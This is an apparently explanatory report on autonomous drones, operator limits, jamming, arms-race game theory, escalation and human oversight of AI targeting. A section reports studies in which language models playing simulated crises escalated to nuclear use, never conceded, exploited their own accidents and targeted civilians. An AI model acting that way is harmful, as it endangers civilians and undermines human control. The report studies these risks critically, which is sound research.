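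Hegseth chose the name Agincourt because English archers beat a larger French army there in 1415. Vincent notes that France went on to win the war. The comparison is also weak because archers took years to train, so England could make cheap longbows far more easily than it could find people to use them.

### Whether mass is still an offset

Hicks placed Replicator in the older tradition of offset strategies by promising a new state of the art "just as America has before". Yet her proposal to counter an adversary's large numbers of weapons with large numbers of American ones looks like the opposite of an offset.

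A contest in drone production would suit China better. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts. Hasik's warning that cheap, intelligent weapons might help China offset the United States applies to such a contest.

The United States may not need as many drones as China, however. In remarks published by the Department of War, Hicks said such weapons could "help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor". An invasion fleet has to cross the sea and land troops, while the defender only has to sink enough ships to prevent the landing. A few thousand well-placed drones might do that, even if China had ten times as many.

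A country short of soldiers can gain from cheap drones if each person directs many of them, but if every drone needs its own pilot, the country with more people regains its advantage. Replicator and its successors therefore count as an offset strategy mainly to the extent that software takes over work that operators now do. The plan involves some delegation from the start, though software need not choose the targets.

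### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers estimate the limit with a formula they call "fan-out", which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

vehicles per operator = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ attention it needs each time) + 1.

If a drone can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, its operator can attend to four others before it needs help again. One person can therefore handle five drones, so 100 drones need 20 operators at a time, or 60 to cover a full day in three eight-hour shifts.

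For one person to handle all 100 drones, the software would have to greatly reduce the attention each drone needs or greatly extend the time it can fly alone. If each drone still flies alone for only eight minutes, the operator can give it about five seconds (480 ÷ 99), which is enough to press a button but rarely enough to tell a tank from a lorry. If each drone still needs two minutes of attention, it has to fly alone for 198 minutes (99 × 2) and deal with nearly everything it meets in that time without asking the operator.

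The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the drones need help one after another. In an attack, all five may reach their targets together, and the last then waits eight minutes for a decision. The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to remember what each drone was doing.

An operator can control more drones by giving orders to groups. If one two-minute order directs 20 drones, the same operator can run five groups, or 100 drones, while software decides which drone goes where. But if each drone finds a different target, and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes 200 minutes. Group orders therefore ease the shortage of operators for flying and searching, but not for approving attacks. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected data-processing speeds and communication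 between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if armed forces used swarms.

### What the experiments found

Early laboratory results were close to the formula's modest numbers. In a simulated search task, Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They thought the limit would depend heavily on the task.

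More recently, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much operators still understood about the fleet as it grew. Six experienced drone pilots used a mixed-reality display to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

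| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

With 15 drones instead of 5, total output more than doubled, but the pilots' knowledge of what the drones were doing fell by almost a third. With the largest fleet, pilots mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for real flights, and one said 15 was for a simulator.

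Six people are too few to give precise figures, and inspecting a building is much easier than fighting. The direction of the result is still worrying for weapons, because a supervisor who waits for alerts depends on the software to detect its own errors. A drone can report that it has lost its satellite signal, but if it mistakes a lorry for a tank, it sends no alert because it has not detected the error.

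The most ambitious trial seems to contradict these limits. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. It studied two commanders in a DARPA field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They took turns wearing a virtual-reality headset and directing a swarm of small ground and flying robots through a mock town. An algorithm estimated their workload from speech, physical activity and other signs. Of its 12,181 estimates, 3.2 per cent were classified as overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

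They managed this by giving orders to groups of robots. A commander chose a "play", such as surveying a building, and software assigned robots with suitable cameras. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

The exercise made targets much easier to identify than they would be in combat. Printed tags stood in for enemy fighters, explosives and civilians, and a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to judge whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The link to the commander's headquarters was also assumed to be reliable, although individual robots sometimes lost contact. The trial is good evidence that one trained person can move 100 robots around a town, but it shows almost nothing about whether that person could approve their attacks responsibly.

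### What a weapon does when it loses its link

CSIS describes the continuous link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Jamming, hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can all cut that link. Adding operators would solve the shortage, but it would not help a drone that can no longer receive their signals.

Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do when that happens. It can abort, by returning or crashing harmlessly. It can carry on with its earlier orders, such as flying to a set of coordinates or homing in on a target the operator has already picked. Or it can search for a target and choose one itself.

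Making drones abort when jammed preserves human control but makes jamming a very effective defence. If jamming stops three drones out of four, the attacker has to launch four for each one that arrives. With $1,000 drones, each arrival then costs $4,000. If each drone needs a crew, each arrival also takes four times as much crew time, which makes the shortage of operators worse.

Orders given before jamming cuts the link work well against a bridge, but if the target is a moving column, the data behind them may be out of date, a problem that also troubled the designers of Assault Breaker. Letting the weapon choose its own target avoids this, but the enemy can then decide, by jamming the link, when the weapon takes over. A commander who plans to approve every attack might lose that ability as the drones pass over a village.

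DARPA's CODE programme tested part of the technology. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, reports that one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or satellite navigation. It also cites DARPA's usual figure of at least one operator per military uncrewed aircraft. CODE showed that aircraft could keep working together when cut off. Whether they should also choose what to attack is a separate question, since they can cooperate without doing so.

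### The evidence from Ukraine

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities, or nearly 24 drones for each missile. Hicks had this kind of mass in mind, and most of it still requires a lot of people.

A strike by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, typically takes three to six people. They include the pilot, someone watching sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. CSIS concludes that "software is the only way out".

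Ukraine's experience shows that a country can fight with huge numbers of drones while people choose the targets, though this takes a lot of skilled labour. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If it uses 300,000 and each occupies five people for two hours, the work comes to three million hours, which 15,000 people could do if each worked 200 hours a month. An army of several hundred thousand can find 15,000 people, although training them is slow and crews near the front are themselves targets.

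Jamming gives Ukraine a stronger reason to automate. Many drones lose their signal in the last few hundred metres, as they drop behind trees or come close to a jammer. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Such a drone would usually count as semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile. If the target passes behind a building, the software may lock on to the next vehicle to emerge, and without a signal nobody can call the drone off. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine.

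How much further either side has gone is uncertain. CSIS writes that no one has fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same article it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the difference may come from the definition of autonomy, which is disputed. A drone that selects and attacks a vehicle by itself meets the Pentagon's definition, but for complete autonomy CSIS also requires it to plan its route and choose how to strike. The claim that the V2U chooses targets comes from Ukrainian intelligence, a party to the war. It is also hard for outsiders to verify, because wreckage may show what software a drone carried but not whether an operator had picked the target before the link failed.

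### Ways to keep a person involved

Several designs keep some human control without a continuous radio link. They differ in whether they deal with jamming, the shortage of operators or both.

| Design | Works under jamming? | Drones per person | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio control | No | One at most | Each target, until impact |
| Fibre-optic cable | Yes | One at most | Each target, until impact |
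| Terminal guidance | Yes, once the pilot has marked the target | About one | Each target, until the final approach |
| Short request for approval | Sometimes | Several | Each target, from a picture |
| Preset target area | Yes | Many | The place, the time and the type of target |

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries video and commands, so radio jamming doesn't affect it. Both sides in Ukraine have used such drones widely since 2024. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian appears, which makes this the best option for human control. But the reel adds weight, the cable can snag or break, and typical ranges are tens of kilometres at most, which is little help across the distances of the Pacific. Each drone also still needs its own pilot.

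A drone could instead search by itself and request approval when it finds something, which would take far less data than piloting. A 20-kilobyte photograph contains 160,000 bits, less than a tenth of a second of video at two million bits per second, so a link too weak for steering might still carry a photograph and a yes-or-no reply. However, the operator would see only what the software selected, and if no reply arrived, the drone would again have to abort or decide for itself.

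Training more operators would also help. One-twentieth of the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wants through reconciliation is about $2.7 billion, which would pay for almost 18,000 operators for a year at an assumed $150,000 each. In three shifts, they could fly about 6,000 drones at once, one per operator. Replicator aimed for roughly that scale, so a lack of money alone does not force the Pentagon to do without operators. But recruiting and training that many people would take longer than signing a contract for software, and the operators would still need working links to their drones.

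Preset areas, such as the valley in the earlier example where a weapon may attack any tank for two hours, deal with both problems but delegate the most to the weapon. Their safety depends mainly on what else might enter the area. If software mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a tank, it will make no such mistakes in a closed valley with no civilians, but it will mark about five lorries as tanks on a road that carries 500 in two hours. Cutting the period to 15 minutes reduces the expected number to about 0.6, but gives the drones much less time to find the tanks.

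## Fear that a rival will delegate first, and the risks when both do

A force with plenty of operators and reliable radio links has less need to delegate, but its leaders may delegate anyway if they expect an enemy to do so first. In May 2016 Robert Work asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines can "make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Scharre quotes the question in his slide presentation *Ground Robotics* and calls the problem a dilemma. Autonomous weapons probably seem a bad idea for legal, ethical and safety reasons, but an enemy may not share those concerns, and "the job of the military is to win wars".

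### The argument and the people who made it

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, gave a fuller version that August. He described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. He said automating that last step would take "nothing". Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) quotes him as concluding that "Others are going to do it" and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't".

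In December 2023 Kendall, by then secretary of the Air Force, was blunter. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told the Reagan National Defense Forum, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He said people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 and whose vice chairman was Work, was more guarded than Kendall. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It said that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law. Another chapter, *AI and Warfare*, warned of a "battlefield disadvantage" if the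 armed forces failed to adopt new ways of fighting with AI, but wanted a human-centred approach to command to remain the standard.

The argument is that delegation gives a decisive advantage and a rival will delegate, so a country that holds back will lose. The conclusion fails if either premise is wrong, and it may fail even if both are right.

### How large the advantage would be

Kendall's tank example is a good argument for delegation in a duel. If two tanks see each other at the same moment and one needs a second for a soldier to fire, the one that fires automatically may destroy it first. In a campaign, however, removing the human decision saves little time until the rest of the kill chain is fast.

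Kendall also combined the speed an enemy gains from software with the speed it gains from worrying less about killing civilians. He said that American forces are careful about civilian deaths and that an enemy who worries less about them can "make decisions more quickly". That second gain comes from accepting more mistakes, and a force could achieve it with human gunners by telling them to check less. To match both gains, the United States would have to copy the enemy's carelessness as well as its software. Army leaders who spoke after Kendall refused to consider being less careful, and a Pentagon spokesman later said that Kendall had never suggested changing the department's policies or values.

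Delegation also gives the enemy something new to attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that an opponent can corrupt a system's training data, feed its sensors misleading inputs or learn to behave in ways that the software misreads. For instance, an enemy could stage a false attack from behind a friendly unit so that a machine that fires back automatically shoots at that unit. Even without interference, the software may make mistakes in places that look different from those it was trained on.

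After leaving office, Kendall added a condition. He said commanders should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, but that they have to be confident it is better, according to Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*. This position is easier to defend than his 2023 claim because it makes the case for delegation depend on test results. It also gives a country no reason to delegate merely because a rival has, since the rival's machines may be fast but make bad decisions.

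### Would China delegate first?

Work based his prediction on his view of authoritarian regimes. In December 2015 he said that they regard people as the weak link and so will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he said the Soviet Union had intended its own reconnaissance-strike complex to be completely automated. A few months later, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he added that weapons able to act alone might appeal to authoritarian regimes because such weapons leave the power to act with a handful of leaders.

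One Soviet plan is weak evidence for a general rule. The theory could also imply the opposite, because leaders who do not trust their officers to use initiative may be just as reluctant to trust software that might start a war without their permission.

Chinese official writing treats AI as the next stage of war, which it calls "intelligentized warfare", meaning war in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party congress called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. Elsa Kania, an American analyst who surveyed Chinese military writing in 2017, found strategists who expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when people could no longer keep up with machines. Some of them seem to hold much the same view as Kendall.

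Other Chinese specialists are more doubtful. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles by officers and defence researchers in 2024. Many writers thought their forces lacked the data, networks and testing that intelligentized warfare would need, and worried whether commanders could understand and trust the systems. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who met Chinese officials and executives for a report published in 2019, heard fears that military AI could lead to unintended escalation. Officers who publish in journals do not set policy, and China has an interest in telling foreigners it is cautious. But the journal articles were written in Chinese for a professional audience, so they are harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

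Outsiders do not know what Chinese commanders are allowed to delegate. NSCAI found that China had published nothing like the American directive on autonomous weapons and that its procedures were secret, "if they exist at all". The commission did point to the Blowfish A3, an exported drone that its Chinese manufacturer advertises as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. As with the American Altius, a company's sales claims do not show how an army will use the weapon.

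Analysts in Beijing face the same problem, because each country treats the other's preparations as evidence of its plans. They can read that the American Air Force secretary expects any side with a human in the loop to lose, that the Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for uncrewed systems, and that the Pentagon's AI strategy says "speed wins". They would have good reason to conclude that the United States plans to delegate first. In the United States, the New York Times editorial board warned in December 2025 that drones would soon find and kill targets together "without any human oversight" and that the country was falling behind, according to DroneXL (2025).

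The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to do so. If a rival follows the same rule, each country will hold back only while it believes the other is doing so. Neither can easily check, because a change of settings can turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. NSCAI saw no feasible way for states to prove which kind they have without opening their code to foreign inspectors.

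### The choice as a two-player game

A simple game shows how much the decision to delegate depends on the rivals' beliefs and on the severity of accidents. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or delegate, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and B's values mirror them. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

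| Outcome | Arms race | Trust game | Arms race, accidents cost every delegator 1.5 | Arms race, accidents cost 1.5 only if both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A delegates | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Only B delegates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both delegate | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's better choice | Delegate, whatever B does | Hold back if B is more than 50% likely to | Hold back, whatever B does | Delegate if B is more than 33% likely to hold back |

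The arms race is the situation that Work and Kendall feared. If B holds back, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, so reassuring A about B's intentions would not change its choice. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

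In the trust game, mutual restraint is worth 4 and delegating alone only 3, perhaps because a war between automated forces would be so dangerous that neither side wants to start delegating. Let p be the probability that B holds back. Holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and delegating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better if 1 + 3p > 2 + p, or p is above one-half. A false report that B has started to delegate could push A's estimate of p below one-half and lead A to delegate, as B had feared.

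NSCAI mixed up these two games when it discussed nuclear weapons. It called the automation of nuclear launch "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but then described a trust game, in which countries would have less incentive to automate if they were confident that others were not doing so. The difference matters because promises and inspections can solve a trust game, but help in a prisoner's dilemma only if someone can punish cheating. The commission recommended joint promises on nuclear launch but rejected a general ban on autonomous weapons. Both positions make sense if automatic nuclear launch brings little advantage and a huge risk, while an autonomous weapon such as a fast anti-aircraft gun brings a large advantage and a modest risk.

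The risk of accidents can also make restraint the better choice. Delegating gains A 1 whatever B does, so A does better to hold back if the expected harm from accidents caused by delegating is above 1. For example, a 1 per cent chance of an accident as bad as losing 150 gives an expected harm of 1.5. If the true chance is 0.5 per cent, the expected harm is 0.75 and delegating is again the better choice. Few governments could tell from peacetime tests which of the two chances was right. Accident risk also deters a government only to the extent that the government counts the harm as its own. A government that ignores half of the harm, because it would fall on foreign civilians or on its successors, would treat an expected harm of 1.5 as 0.75 and delegate when it should not.

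If the danger comes mainly from two automated forces meeting each other, the last column applies and the situation is a game of chicken. A does best by delegating while B holds back, but if B is sure to delegate, A should hold back. The risk of an accident can therefore encourage each side to delegate early and publicly, because it would deter the other from following.

These games are much simpler than real decisions, because governments delegate some tasks and keep others, and they can change their minds after seeing what a rival does. A country might let machines intercept missiles but still require a person to approve every attack on a crewed ship.

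### Why a lead would not last

Being first is worth less if the rival can soon catch up. Work said in 2015 that American planners in the 1970s knew the Soviet Union could not follow them in computing, but that "we can't make that assumption" about AI. He compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when every major power could buy radios, tanks and aircraft, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. Scharre describes a more direct case of copying, in which Israel sold its radar-hunting Harpy drone to China, which reportedly reverse-engineered it and built its own version.

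Software spreads more easily than drones do. Chinese companies developed four of the eight leading language models in a test described below. An army can download some of the best models and run them on its own computers.

Suppose the arms-race numbers are values per month, the rivalry lasts ten years, and B needs six months to copy A. If A delegates first, it gains 1 a month for six months. Both sides then delegate, and each loses 1 a month compared with mutual restraint for the remaining 114 months. A ends up with a net loss of 108. On these assumptions, A benefits from delegating first only if B takes more than five years to copy it.

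Copying also reduces what a country loses by waiting. If B delegates first and A can follow in six months, A loses 1 a month until then, or 6 in total. A government could therefore develop and test an autonomous weapon, keep it out of service, and field it only if a rival fielded one.

This policy has two problems. A war might begin during those six months, and a country that expects one soon will not care about the following nine and a half years. Keeping a tested weapon in storage also looks to the rival much like preparing to delegate. Some parts of a military system take longer to copy than the model, such as realistic training data, crews who know when the software fails, and links between services. A country could therefore have its rival's model within weeks and still need years to use it well.

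### When automated forces meet

The commission expected future warfare to "pit algorithm against algorithm", as quoted in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. Each side can test its own algorithm thoroughly but cannot test it against the enemy's, which is secret.

Two rules that are harmless separately can produce runaway escalation when each responds to the other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, probably because that seller did not own the book and would have to buy a copy. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the higher one passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

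The same arithmetic applies to two forces that answer each attack automatically. Suppose A's software replies with 90 per cent of the force it has received, and B's with 120 per cent. Each full exchange multiplies the force used by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If an exchange takes ten seconds, there are 60 in ten minutes, and the force grows about a hundredfold (1.08⁶⁰ ≈ 101). If B had chosen 110 per cent, the multiplier would be 0.99 and the fighting would slowly die down. A's designers cannot tell whether their seemingly cautious setting will calm the fighting, because that also depends on B's setting, which they do not know. If people approved each reply and took ten minutes to do so, there would be time to telephone the other side after the first exchange.

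The best-known real case is the stock market's "flash crash", which Scharre lists among the warnings for autonomous weapons. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. American regulators traced the fall to a fund that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The fund's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. The slide in futures stopped after the Chicago exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

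Others have disputed how much the fund mattered. American prosecutors later said a British trader had contributed to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. If the prosecutors were right, the case also shows how someone can profit by feeding false signals to other people's algorithms.

War lacks most of what limited the damage in the market. An exchange could pause every trader at once, and afterwards the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades at absurd prices. Nobody can pause both sides of a battle or reverse the sinking of a ship. But ships need hours to move and launchers run out of missiles, while traders can buy and sell thousands of times a second. Distance and limited ammunition therefore give people time to intervene, even if nobody planned it that way. The comparison fits cyberattacks and jamming best, because they are quick and easy to repeat. It shows that a runaway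 interaction is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one is between two navies.

RAND explored the problem with human players in a late 2019 war game, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. RAND published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players faced a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous systems were common on both sides, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might visibly throw away the steering wheel to force the other to swerve.

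The report also suggests that machines would be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempt to de-escalate. One game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. People also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so their expectations about AI shaped part of the result.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since used real AI systems as the players. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models separately, having each one play all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tension over the course of the game. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback.

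In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move was told it was an accident.

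Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and in two other cases the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

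Deadlines had the largest effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of them. Opposing models that had come to expect restraint did not predict the change. A general who had seen the same model advise caution in a dozen open-ended exercises could be just as surprised. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

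At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The models could not tell an opponent's accident from a deliberate attack, and one would expect the same of people. Some also tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the enemy would now think them reckless. In a real crisis, a leader might instead explain the accident to the other side, as American and Soviet leaders could from 1963 over a direct teletype link.

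Other studies use simpler questions and many more trials. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios with different countries in charge and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In a crisis, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, almost always the threat. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. These results contrast sharply with the 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 in Payne's games. The model versions differ, but the format probably matters more. A single question includes no history of insults, bluffs and losses for a model to respond to, so a model that passes this kind of test may still escalate in a long confrontation.

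The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent (42 per cent for DeepSeek), a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks such a model once gets a firm recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite. The models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

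Models may also show less restraint towards civilians as a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now old. All three selected civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA-3.1 did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini-2.5 about 0.9 times. A measure of the models' tolerance for civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

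It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real war. The games offered fixed lists of actions, and Jensen and colleagues note that their questions left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it for 19 per cent of those on escalation, mostly to suggest a mixture of the listed options. Payne's games had winners and losers, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, which may have encouraged the models to act dramatically. No officials had to live with the outcome. Most of the studies also lack a human comparison, though Lamparth and colleagues did make one and found language models more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The newest models may also behave differently.

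Simple changes can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the early experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

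Their result rests on one model and ten runs of each version, and tension still rose over the 14 days. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. This matters if both sides use AI, because instructions that can make a model calmer are easy to change. A commander who fears that a calm model will lose to an aggressive one can delete the sentence about de-escalation or add one about winning.

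### How faster warning could steady a crisis

AI could also make escalation less likely. False alarms and surprise have caused some of the most dangerous moments in past crises, and better analysis could reduce both. Robert Work hoped that learning machines would detect early signs of a covert attack, such as Russia's unmarked soldiers in Crimea, which would give diplomats more time. NSCAI wanted only people to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but thought AI should help with early warning by comparing several sensors, which might eliminate false detections.

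Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each produce a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour only once in a million hours, or about 114 years. Software can compare the two systems' warnings in seconds, which would leave leaders nearly all of the half hour or so that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive to make a decision.

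The benefit depends on the sensors being independent. If only 1 per cent of false alarms have a shared cause, such as the exercise data that reached American screens in 1979, a double false alarm happens about once every 11 years. Waiting for two sensors to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each detects 95 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will detect only about 90 per cent. A country that is confident its missiles would survive a first strike can accept this lower detection rate, because it can wait for the explosions before replying.

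The effect of faster analysis on a crisis depends partly on what the software can find. Software that recognises a launch makes it safer to wait, but software that tracks an enemy's missile lorries and submarines could threaten the enemy's retaliatory forces and give it a reason to launch early or automate the launch. Many of the same satellites and image-recognition programs could do either job, and the enemy would struggle to tell which one they were doing.

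## How human oversight holds up under speed and volume

Officials who defend fast AI targeting usually point out that a person still makes the final decision. That person protects civilians and friendly troops only if they would notice a bad target and could stop the attack in time.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that did not come from the machine, enough time to use it, the competence to understand it, and the power to refuse without penalty. In the false missile alarm of 1979 and the Kabul drone strike of 2021, whether there was an independent check mattered more than how much time the reviewers had.

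Reviewers can lose the power to refuse a target even when no one orders them to approve it. Suppose approving a target takes one click, while refusing it takes a written explanation to a superior who reports the number of strikes every day. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, many reviewers will approve doubtful targets.

In a hypothetical campaign, software proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 20 wrong targets through. If a faster pace cuts the catch rate to 20 per cent, 80 get through. In both cases, a spokesman could truthfully say that a person approved every attack.

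More time helps only with errors that the reviewer can see. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors show up on the screen, for instance because the image contains a school bus, and the other 60 come from old records that look normal. A reviewer who studies only that screen will approve at least 60 wrong targets, even with an hour to review each one.

Adding a second reviewer has the same limit. If the first catches 80 of 100 errors and the second, working from different information, catches 80 per cent of the remaining 20, only 4 get through. If both rely on the same record and miss the same errors, 20 still get through.

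### How readily people take a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

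Participants judged from the shape of a pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions said the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

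Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

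The advice was right about half the time, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. The task was also very hard for most people. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how many wrong targets they would approve.

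### Military cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To separate good decisions from bad ones, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

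| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong, after adjusting for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

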